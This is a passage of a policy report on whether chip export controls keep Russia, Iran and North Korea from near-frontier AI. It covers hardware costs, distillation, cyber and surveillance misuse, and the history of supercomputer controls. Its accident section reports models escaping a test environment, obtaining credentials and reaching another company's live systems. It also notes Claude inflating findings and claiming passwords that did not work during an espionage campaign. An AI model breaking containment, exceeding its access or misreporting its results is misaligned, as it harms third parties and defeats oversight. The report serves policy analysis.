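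Even Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would fit in the 2.3 terabytes of memory in one server with eight B300s. Moonshot recommends a much larger group of processors, presumably to serve many people efficiently.

Using a model heavily requires much more hardware. If a government ran 10,000 copies of an AI agent around the clock, each producing 50 tokens a second, it would need to generate 500,000 tokens a second. Assuming a B300 server could produce 10,000 tokens a second when serving many users at once, the government would need 50 servers, or 400 chips. These would cost $150 million at the Chinese grey-market price of $3 million a server. Chip controls can therefore limit how much a government uses a model even if they fail to stop it from getting one.

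### What does it cost to adapt a model?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, such as military documents or conversations in Persian. By the usual formula, fine-tuning the model above on a billion tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 1 billion, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/33,000 of the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run. On B300s at the same efficiency as before, it would take 93 chip-hours and cost about $670 at the American rental rate of $7.19 an hour, compared with 3.1 million chip-hours and $22 million for the 10^25 run.

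Memory is again the bigger constraint. Adjusting every parameter at the standard 16 bytes each requires 32 terabytes of memory, or 112 B300s, even though the work would take less than an hour. Engineers can avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If the added parameters number 1 percent of the original ones, they need only 320 gigabytes on top of the model itself, and the whole job fits in one B300 server. The result may be somewhat worse for large changes in behaviour. Preparing good examples and repeating failed attempts would probably cost far more than the chip time, and teaching a model new reasoning skills takes much more computing than this example.

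Some governments could afford to pre-train their own model. At three times $35,000 each, the 3,600 H100s in the table would cost Iran about $380 million, or 5 percent of its 2024 military spending. But Iran would have to smuggle in thousands of chips and keep them working together, and the experiments before the final run would take several times as much chip time as the run itself. The result might be something like Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which some open-weight models easily beat. A government might accept this to avoid depending on foreigners, or because it fears that a foreign model contains hidden behaviour, but downloading a model is the better choice for nearly every practical purpose.

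*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) similarly concludes that a country with little AI capability of its own can control how it runs and deploys models but cannot train them at the leaders' pace.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both estimates are well within the one-year limit for frontier-adjacent AI. On this evidence, even North Korea could have a frontier-adjacent model by downloading one instead of training it.

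A lag in months measures how long an open model takes to match a closed one, but not how much better the leading models are in the meantime. The British institute and its American counterpart tested K3 in July 2026 on 41 real flaws in browser software, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole 32-step attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them.

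The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest, because tuning to well-known tests raises followers' scores here too, and companies may have better models that they have not released. Testers also run models on good hardware with plenty of time for each task. A government with one server might have to use a smaller model or give it less time to reason, so its effective lag could be much longer than four months. But the figures may also overstate the disadvantage of using a downloaded model, because no company monitors its users and its owner can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

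### Distillation and theft

Distillation helps open-weight models stay close to the frontier. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would make up the billion tokens in the fine-tuning example. Even at an assumed $20 per million tokens, they would cost only $20,000. The developer could not have written such examples as cheaply itself, but it still needs a good base model to train on them.

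In September 2026 Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. VOA, which reported both accusations, notes that Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. VOA's report includes no reply from Zhipu.

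Moonshot's denial is about the source of K3's gains, so it could be true even if people connected with the company collected OpenAI's outputs but gained little from them or wanted them for a later model. The accusers are competitors, and their evidence is presumably in customer records that outsiders cannot inspect. For a government that only downloads the models, the dispute matters mainly because it affects how good the next ones will be.

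Such a government could also distil commercial models itself. Kim notes that in August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that North Korean technology workers were using commercial AI services overseas, partly to disguise their identities. These workers could also use their accounts to collect training examples, though probably only on a small scale to avoid attention.

Stealing a model's parameters would let a government avoid both the lag and the safeguards. A terabyte of parameters fits on a portable drive and takes just over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit line. The thieves would then need as much hardware as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or more if the stolen model is larger. North Korea's hackers have stolen from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, so such a theft is plausible, but no reliable public evidence shows that any of these three governments has stolen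 a frontier model. At present, a thief's advantage over a downloader may last only a few months, so theft would matter most if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work.

### Can suppliers cut these governments off?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation.

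The order is strong evidence that relying on a closed model is risky. The order hurt allies more than the governments considered here, which had little lawful access to lose. Users of an open-weight model, by contrast, have their own copy, so a licence rule cannot switch off a model on a disconnected server in Pyongyang. Barnett argues that even a government that agreed to delete a model could not prove to others that it had destroyed every copy.

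Suppliers can, however, stop releasing improved models. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models are more vulnerable to political decisions than commonly assumed. The Chinese government could forbid companies from publishing their best models, or the companies could start charging for them. US chip controls also slow releases. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, Zhipu's next model, due in November 2026, was late, and one source thought the new limits on renting chips abroad could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that without foreign computing, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

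A model that trails the frontier by four to seven months on release stops being frontier-adjacent five to eight months later if nothing replaces it. Cutting off access to new models would therefore soon leave Russia, Iran and North Korea well behind the leaders, with little prospect of catching up on their own hardware. They would still have the models they had already downloaded, and their engineers could go on adapting them. If one of those models is already good enough for a government's purpose, cutting off later versions would not prevent that use.

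## What could a government do with AI just behind the frontier?

Whether a model is good enough depends on what the government wants it for. Some harms need only a model above a fixed level of ability. A model that can break into a poorly defended company network today will still be able to do so after better models appear, unless the company improves its defences. Other harms, such as reading all the messages a population sends, grow with the number of copies of the model a government can run. Some also depend on being ahead of a rival. For example, software for jamming an enemy's radar is of little use if the enemy has already used its own AI to counter it.

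To reach a fixed level of ability, a government needs only enough chips to train or run one model. Running a thousand copies takes far more chips than running ten. Staying ahead of a rival is the hardest to do on cheap hardware, because the number of chips needed depends on how many the rival has. Most uses of AI require more than one of these, and hacking requires all three.

### Breaking into computer networks

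The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed a second simulated network, which the earlier version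 had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Nobody was defending these networks, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given the model access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

This is the network on which Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack (joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On this test, K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

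A government can make up for a success rate of one in ten by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeded 60 percent of the time would need only three. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65 in early 2026. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about £1,400.

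K3 succeeded once in ten tries, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. It might also fail for the same reason every time on a particular network. On a real network, each failure would give the defenders another chance to notice the attack. The British agency behind the cost estimate found that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect.

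The number of attempts depends on hardware. An attempt of 100 million tokens would take just under three hours on a server with eight B300s, at the 10,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, so one server could make about eight attempts a day. A server with no AI chips, producing 18 tokens a second, would need about two months for a single attempt. Both would probably be faster in practice, because many of the tokens are earlier text that the model rereads, which takes less time than writing.

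Hackers have already used AI in this way against real targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

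In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, one operator could supervise about 25 such tasks at once. The 10,000 agents in the previous section's example, which needed 400 B300s, would need about 400 supervisors. The real number would probably be higher because people had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

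This account comes from Anthropic alone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the group's tools were mostly free and unsophisticated, and that AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. But the campaign used a model that is now more than a year old, and K3 very likely matches the best models of July 2025. A government that downloaded K3 could probably run a similar campaign on its own machines, where no company could close its account.

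Well-defended networks are harder to attack, because the attacker's model may have to beat a better model used by the defender. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model one year behind the frontier could handle tasks about a sixth as long as the leader's. AISI measured this on separate exercises, not whole attacks, and the newest models have since improved faster than this trend.

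A government with a model just behind the frontier would therefore be a serious threat to a hospital with outdated software, but less of a threat to a bank that uses the best models to find flaws in its own software. The bank still has to fix those flaws in time, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### Watching and persuading people

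AI surveillance depends mostly on how many copies of a model a government can run. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs used to have many teams of analysts but now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. If each investigation took an analyst two working days, 3,000 a month would require about 300 analysts. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

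None of these surveillance operations used Anthropic's most capable models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, says AI has made surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Banning an account doesn't always end the operation. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators, and the government then ran it locally with other models.

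For a rough estimate of the hardware mass surveillance might need, suppose a government wants a model to read all the messages of 20 million people, who each write 1,000 tokens a day. The model would have to read about 230,000 tokens a second, which would take 23 of the B300 servers described above, or roughly 185 chips. The true number might be much lower, because models read text faster than they write it and a smaller model could probably do most of the sorting. Collecting the messages could easily be harder than getting the chips.

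AI's main advantage in persuasion seems to be its speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and elite competitive debaters moved them about 8 points more. The debaters had helped to choose the topics and been paid to prepare. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

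The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and reply length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that a model somewhat behind the frontier could be nearly as persuasive, though the experiments used only leading American models.

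The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas a propagandist must first find an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, whose members posed as Americans to campaign against new US data centres. Anthropic found one person producing political posts in Kenya in batches of 50, but the posts reached no real people outside a network of fake accounts and local influencers. More computing power would have produced more posts without necessarily attracting more readers.

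### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half also had the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off.

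Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which is not a significant difference. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but that difference could have been chance. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would finish the core tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

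The result is weak evidence about how much AI would help a government that employs specialists. Many of the beginners failed at practical techniques that a trained biologist already knows, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists can also recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A state laboratory would want help with harder problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and the trial did not measure how well AI helps experts with those. The trial also provided the equipment and materials, which an amateur might struggle to get but a government could buy.

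Anthropic says its 2025 models tested well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it considers its current models more capable. It is still unclear how much the current models would help a state laboratory. If they did help, a team of specialists would need only a few copies, which a single server could probably run.

### Automated AI research

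Having more compute than a rival matters most if AI can do AI research. If a model can come up with ideas, write the code to test them, run experiments and interpret the results, a developer can do more research by adding chips. The discoveries improve the next model, which then does better research. A country that started slightly ahead could build up a large lead and use it in weapons design or cyber operations.

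Barnett warns that a model just behind the frontier could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A government with too few chips for a large training run could use copies of an existing model to find ways of training the next one with less compute. It would also avoid having to recruit many leading researchers. Barnett observes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so hiring many of them for a secret project might attract attention.

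But a rival with more chips could run more copies of its automated researchers and test more of their ideas. Denain and Wu's figures on research spending suggest that experiments already use a large share of a laboratory's compute. If a government had many automated researchers but few chips, most of those researchers might be left waiting for results.

The better-equipped side would progress faster, but how much faster is uncertain. Suppose it has 20 times as much compute. If the speed of research rose in proportion to compute, it would advance 20 times as fast. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, it would advance about 2.5 times as fast. Even at that lower speed, a gap equal to six months of the follower's progress would grow to about two years' worth within a year. The follower could narrow the gap by copying published ideas or stealing secret ones.

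China would be short of chips in a contest over automated research. Its estimated total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents is about a fifth of what Nvidia makes in a year, and a state project would get only part of it. For most other harmful uses of AI, a government can stop buying chips once it has enough, but in automated research the number it needs keeps rising as long as its rival keeps buying.

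### What does AI add to existing state power?

A near-frontier model might not add much to what governments can already do with their hackers, weapons laboratories and censors. OpenAI said in October 2025 that hostile users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models (The Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI has also described a Chinese operation against government critics that used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and local AI models, according to the news site CyberScoop. That operation could presumably have gone ahead without AI, but more slowly.

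For China, the doubt is partly justified. Most known cases involve things its security services could already do with enough people. But making a practice much cheaper can also make it much more common. An agency that could afford to investigate only prominent dissidents might start investigating everyone they talk to. It would also need fewer employees who might refuse an order or leak a document.

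Speed can help even an experienced agency. Anthropic describes an espionage group, apparently part of the Russian state's Midnight Blizzard hacking operation, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's tools, AI agents rewrote them until they went undetected. Previously, attackers needed time and skilled labour to respond to each detection.

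Less capable states and armed groups may gain the most. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance systems for rockets and missiles. A field test of one rocket apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. Mali's consultant seems to have got further, since the government used his surveillance system. In both cases, AI did work that a richer state could have hired engineers to do.

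Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable rather than typical, and it often cannot see what users achieved after they left its service. The evidence still suggests that AI adds most where a government has the least expertise. Most such governments can't train a near-frontier model but can download one. China gains less from AI in routine surveillance and hacking, and it also has good open-weight models for this work. A state training programme would therefore matter to Beijing mainly for competing with the United States in AI research and for attacking well-defended targets, or as insurance in case Chinese companies fell behind.

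### Accidents in a secret programme

A government could also lose control of its own system. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of a test environment it had believed was isolated. The models, running with reduced safeguards, obtained login details, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Meta said its AI had also hacked another company.

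Woodward and Rogoyski object to the popular description of OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue". They think the models followed their instructions to find complex routes through a computer system, and that OpenAI had not reliably enforced any boundaries. If they are right, the accident was a failure of containment. That is still a concern, because containment takes careful engineering and a hurried programme might cut corners.

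A shortage of chips would add to the temptation to cut back on safety tests, since they need the same hardware as training and experiments. Barnett also suggests that governments may feel especially strong pressure to build models that automate AI research, because the danger is less obvious than with models designed for attacks.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find and fix. Fewer outside experts could examine the system, and staff might not be able to ask colleagues elsewhere for help. After an escape, OpenAI could warn the public, but the people running a secret programme would have a strong reason not to tell anyone, even the victim.

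On the other hand, a secret programme would have fewer users than a commercial service and could keep its model off the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise good containment without owning a frontier model, and military laboratories have long experience of guarding dangerous materials. But a government that wanted to hack foreign networks would eventually have to connect its model to them.

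The evidence on accidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them, so it can't be used to estimate how often a secret programme would fail. A model behind the frontier would probably do less damage if it escaped. OpenAI's models found and used a previously unknown flaw, whereas K3 could not fully exploit even the known browser flaws in its test. The potential damage will grow as models behind the frontier improve.

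## Has cheap hardware defeated computing controls before?

The US restricted exports of computers for decades before it restricted AI chips, and buyers tried cheap substitutes then too. The closest precedent is the effort to keep supercomputers from the Soviet Union, China and other rivals. Clusters of ordinary computers undermined that effort in the 1990s. India and China also built their own supercomputers after the US refused to supply them, and the US Air Force built one out of PlayStation consoles to save money.

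### How the supercomputer threshold aged

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of the world's ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a score, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). A computer counted as a supercomputer if it scored at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like the score US officials now use for AI chips, MTOPS combined a computer's calculation speed with the length of the numbers it processed. It took little account of memory or the links between processors.

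An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) warned that advances in computing had made fixed thresholds obsolete. The table shows how the threshold changed for countries such as China and Russia. The later figures come from *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002), two reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

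| Date | Threshold, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first two are thresholds for special safeguards and the later ones are thresholds for an export licence.

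Officials mostly set the limit by following the market. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight mass-market processors, scoring 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. By then a single mass-market processor could score 3,000 to 4,000, or 15 to 20 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer. GAO complained that officials had not checked what they were giving up. The officials' report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 military uses known to run on computers within the new limit.

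### Which computers could anyone still control?

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls make sense only if an important military problem requires a powerful computer, a hostile country could use one to solve it, and governments can keep track of the computers. Tracking becomes harder when a computer is small, cheap, old, easy to upgrade, sold through dealers or sold in large numbers. The Challenge server from the American company Silicon Graphics had most of these features. Several thousand were in use, and a customer could buy a small version and plug in more processors later without telling anyone.

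In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues judged that governments could no longer control computers rated below 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They expected this threshold to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) at first objected that the Stanford study offered no solid evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. For example, the study said that tracking might become difficult at 200 machines or at several thousand. GAO also found that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US suppliers without restrictions. But after the US relaxed its controls in 1996, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers.

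Two years later, GAO itself called the controls ineffective. The licensing rules applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could import any number of ordinary computers and connect them in a cluster. Engineers had already built clusters that scored about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the new limit. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

However, clusters could do only some of a supercomputer's work. Goodman and colleagues reported that the networks in clusters were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside more tightly connected machines. Clusters handled image analysis well because each computer could process its own pictures, but they did badly at weather prediction because the calculation for each region depends on neighbouring regions.

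GAO cites an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build. GAO also warned against adding up the scores of the computers in a cluster, because this ignores the time they spend exchanging results. The figure of 70,000 MTOPS may therefore overstate what a cluster could do.

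Some military problems could not be split across multiple computers. Industry experts estimated that companies sold only about 300 machines a year suited to these problems, few enough for officials to track. This helps explain why Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still considered hardware controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

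The controls probably did little to speed up clustering, because companies developed fast processors and networks for commercial customers, who would have wanted them anyway. Ordinary hardware took about nine years to go from well below the 1991 threshold to far above it.

### India's PARAM computers

The American refusal had a much clearer effect in India. In the mid-1980s the Indian government planned to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. After the United States refused the sale, India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build one instead, according to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*. *C-DAC's PARAM* (Kuvelkar, 2019) identifies the refused machine as a Cray, then the leading American make.

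The United States had allowed India one Cray. Goodman and colleagues report that the weather bureau installed it, an X-MP, in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, says the refused machine was a Y-MP, a later and more powerful model.

C-DAC delivered its first computer, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* gives the machine's rating as one billion calculations per second, about what C-DAC had aimed for. By 1995 more than 30 PARAM systems were running in India and five other countries, including Canada and Germany.

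A high rating did not prove that a PARAM could forecast the weather as well as a Cray. C-DAC employed over a hundred software developers, and according to Goodman and colleagues, one of its main concerns was adapting programs to the new design. In 1998 GAO still believed that Indian, Russian and Chinese supercomputers had limited capabilities, though that year C-DAC unveiled a machine about 100 times as fast as its first.

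India also depended on foreign suppliers. C-DAC built the PARAM 8000 with transputers, British processors that were easy to connect, and added Intel processors in its next model. The United States had refused to sell India a finished supercomputer, but India could still buy the parts for one. Without foreign processors, C-DAC could not have built these machines, because India had no factories that could make the processors.

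### The Air Force's PlayStations

In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built its Condor Cluster from 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles, 168 graphics processors and 84 servers. Popular Science's *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010) put the cost at about $2 million and the speed at 500 trillion calculations per second. The laboratory estimated that it had paid 5 to 10 percent of the price of an equivalent computer, which implies a normal price of $20 million to $40 million. An Air Force account, Graham's *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read correct input* (2010), gives the number of consoles as 1,716, which hardly changes the result.

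The Air Force used Condor for radar enhancement, pattern recognition and satellite images, according to *US Air Force connects 1,760 PlayStation 3's to build supercomputer* (2010). Much of this work can be split into separate pieces. An earlier report, Route Fifty's *PlayStations power Air Force 'supercomputer'* (2010), said the connections between consoles were slow by supercomputer standards, which limited which programs ran efficiently. It also said the team had just ordered most of the consoles, so the full cluster took less than a year to complete.

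No export control influenced this project, since the Air Force could have bought any computer on the market. But the project shows that a manufacturer can stop buyers from repurposing its cheap hardware. GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s* reports that the Air Force worked with Sony to get older consoles, because the newer Slim model did not let users install a different operating system.

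### China's TaihuLight

In February 2015, the United States tried to restrict parts as well as finished machines. Officials added China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres to a list of buyers that need a licence (Federal Register, 2015). They later explained that the university had used American processors in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work (Federal Register, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry*, 2019). The 2015 decision stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade the university's Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world.

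Sixteen months later a different Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with nearly three times the speed. Its 40,960 processors were designed and made in China, according to *Highlights* (2016) from TOP500, which ranks supercomputers. It performed 93 quadrillion calculations per second on the ranking's standard test, 74 percent of its theoretical maximum. Computing researcher Rupp (2016) put the cost at about $270 million, including the building, research and software.

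The refusal probably did not start the TaihuLight project, though it may have brought it more money or a higher priority. Engineers could hardly have designed a new processor, made 40,960 of them and assembled the computer in the 16 months after the refusal. The same developer had already installed a supercomputer with an earlier Chinese processor in 2011 (TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine*). Each TaihuLight processor, after five years of work, was about 22 times as fast as its predecessor.

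TaihuLight's ranking also exaggerates how well it could replace American hardware. The ranking test solves a huge set of equations and uses each number many times after fetching it, so slow memory does little harm. TaihuLight used DDR3 memory, then common in personal computers, which would slow it down in work that constantly needs new data.

In April 2021, US officials turned to the companies that design the chips, adding Sunway Microelectronics, Phytium and five other Chinese organisations to the same list (Federal Register (2021)).

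### What carries over to AI chips?

Thresholds for AI chips are becoming outdated too. The score above which US officials refuse most sales to China rose about fourfold between October 2022 and January 2026. The threshold for supercomputers rose about eightfold over the same length of time in the 1990s. The comparison is loose, because AI chips below the new limit still need a licence and officials had tightened the rules between those dates. But any fixed score will eventually cover ordinary products, as the dispute over gaming cards already shows.

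The old controls also relied on a score that left out memory. In 2000 a Defense Department official told GAO about a proposal to control computers partly by how fast data moved from memory to the processor. Today's limits on HBM and on the memory speed of licensed chips are similar.

By the Stanford study's standards, AI chips look even harder to track than the servers of 1995. They are small, many pass through resellers, and Nvidia makes millions a year, while Goodman and colleagues worried about a few thousand machines. The scale of chip smuggling suggests that their concern applies to AI chips too.

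In each period, cheap hardware has done best at work that can be split into independent pieces. Clusters and PlayStations were good at analysing images, and Huawei's chips are better at inference than at training. Training a large model is harder to divide because, as in weather forecasting, the chips must constantly exchange results.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is who makes the parts. Anyone building a cluster in 2000 could buy processors that companies sold by the million, and GAO reported that factories around the world made the network equipment. A Chinese company that wants to make competitive AI chips needs HBM, which only a few companies make well, and advanced lithography machines, which only ASML sells. TaihuLight avoided the need for HBM by doing without fast memory. But its 40,960 processors show that China can gather tens of thousands of domestic chips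 for one project, and a training run the size of Kimi K3's would need a similar number of Huawei chips.

Clustering is also no longer a way round the rules, as it was in the 1990s, when buyers could combine uncontrolled computers to compete with a single controlled one. The leading AI companies now train on clusters too, with better chips, so connecting more chips does not give a weaker rival the same advantage. Goodman and colleagues noticed this change in 1995. Soviet, Chinese and Indian engineers had long made up for slow processors by using many of them, but that advantage shrank once Western companies began doing the same.

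The older controls mostly restricted computing for fixed tasks. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that the computing needed for a given military problem tends to fall as methods improve, while the computers anyone can buy get faster. Controls on computers for that problem must therefore eventually fail. According to GAO, the US Energy Department concluded in 1998 that a new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that needs only a fixed level of ability, such as one for breaking into poorly defended networks.

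It does not apply to a government trying to stay near the frontier, where a substitute that matches the best hardware one year may be nearly useless a decade later. If TaihuLight ran at its rated speed and gained no speed from using shorter numbers, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take it two and a half years. Meituan's 50,000 domestic chips apparently did the same amount of computation in about five weeks.

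## Do controls still deter, or only delay?

Chip controls can prevent a government from ever getting an AI capability, delay that capability, make the project more expensive, or persuade the government not to try. A control can have one of these effects without the others. For example, it could make a project five times as expensive without preventing or delaying it. A two-year delay gives hospitals two more years to secure their networks, even if the project eventually succeeds.

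US officials have mostly aimed at delay. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules on memory and equipment as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the aim as making the American lead over China as large as possible. By that standard, the controls could succeed even if China eventually gets everything the United States has now.

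### When does a higher price put a government off?

A government has reason to go ahead if it thinks a capability is worth more than the programme will cost. Suppose the programme costs C with unrestricted hardware and P times as much under the controls, and the capability is worth V to the government. The higher price changes the decision only if

C < V < P × C

The cost estimates above put a programme like Kimi K3's at $0.7 billion with lawfully bought Nvidia chips and $3.9 billion with Huawei's. Controls that left only Huawei's chips available would deter a government that valued the result at $2 billion, but not one that valued it at $10 billion. A government that valued it at $500 million wouldn't start the programme even without controls.

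Doubts about whether the project will work can also deter planners. If they see only a 30 percent chance of success, a $10 billion capability has an expected value of $3 billion, which is less than the Huawei programme costs. DeepSeek's reported failure to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025 may therefore have discouraged planners more than any price rise. A successful V5 would encourage them.

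The value of training a model also depends on the alternatives. If a government can download a near-frontier model for free, training its own is worth only what that model would add. For Iran or North Korea, that is probably little compared with the cost, so free models may do more than chip controls to deter them from training. But both governments could still get the capability by downloading a model.

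A quantity cap works regardless of what the government is willing to pay. If a project needs 50,000 chips and only 20,000 exist, V does not matter. Real caps leak, however, and the price of the chips that get through rises as the cap tightens, as when the price of a smuggled B300 server tripled in 2026. A leaky cap therefore steeply raises the buyer's price until sellers run out of chips.

There is no good evidence that chip controls have persuaded any government to abandon an AI programme, though a government that quietly dropped the idea would leave little trace. China instead plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026).

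### How long does a price penalty delay a fixed capability?

A government that can't or won't pay the higher price can wait for training to become more efficient. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g every year. With unrestricted chips, the government's budget would buy exactly C. With a penalty of P, the same budget buys C ÷ P. After t years the capability takes C ÷ g^t, so the government can afford it once g^t equals P. Taking logarithms gives

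delay in years = ln(P) ÷ ln(g)

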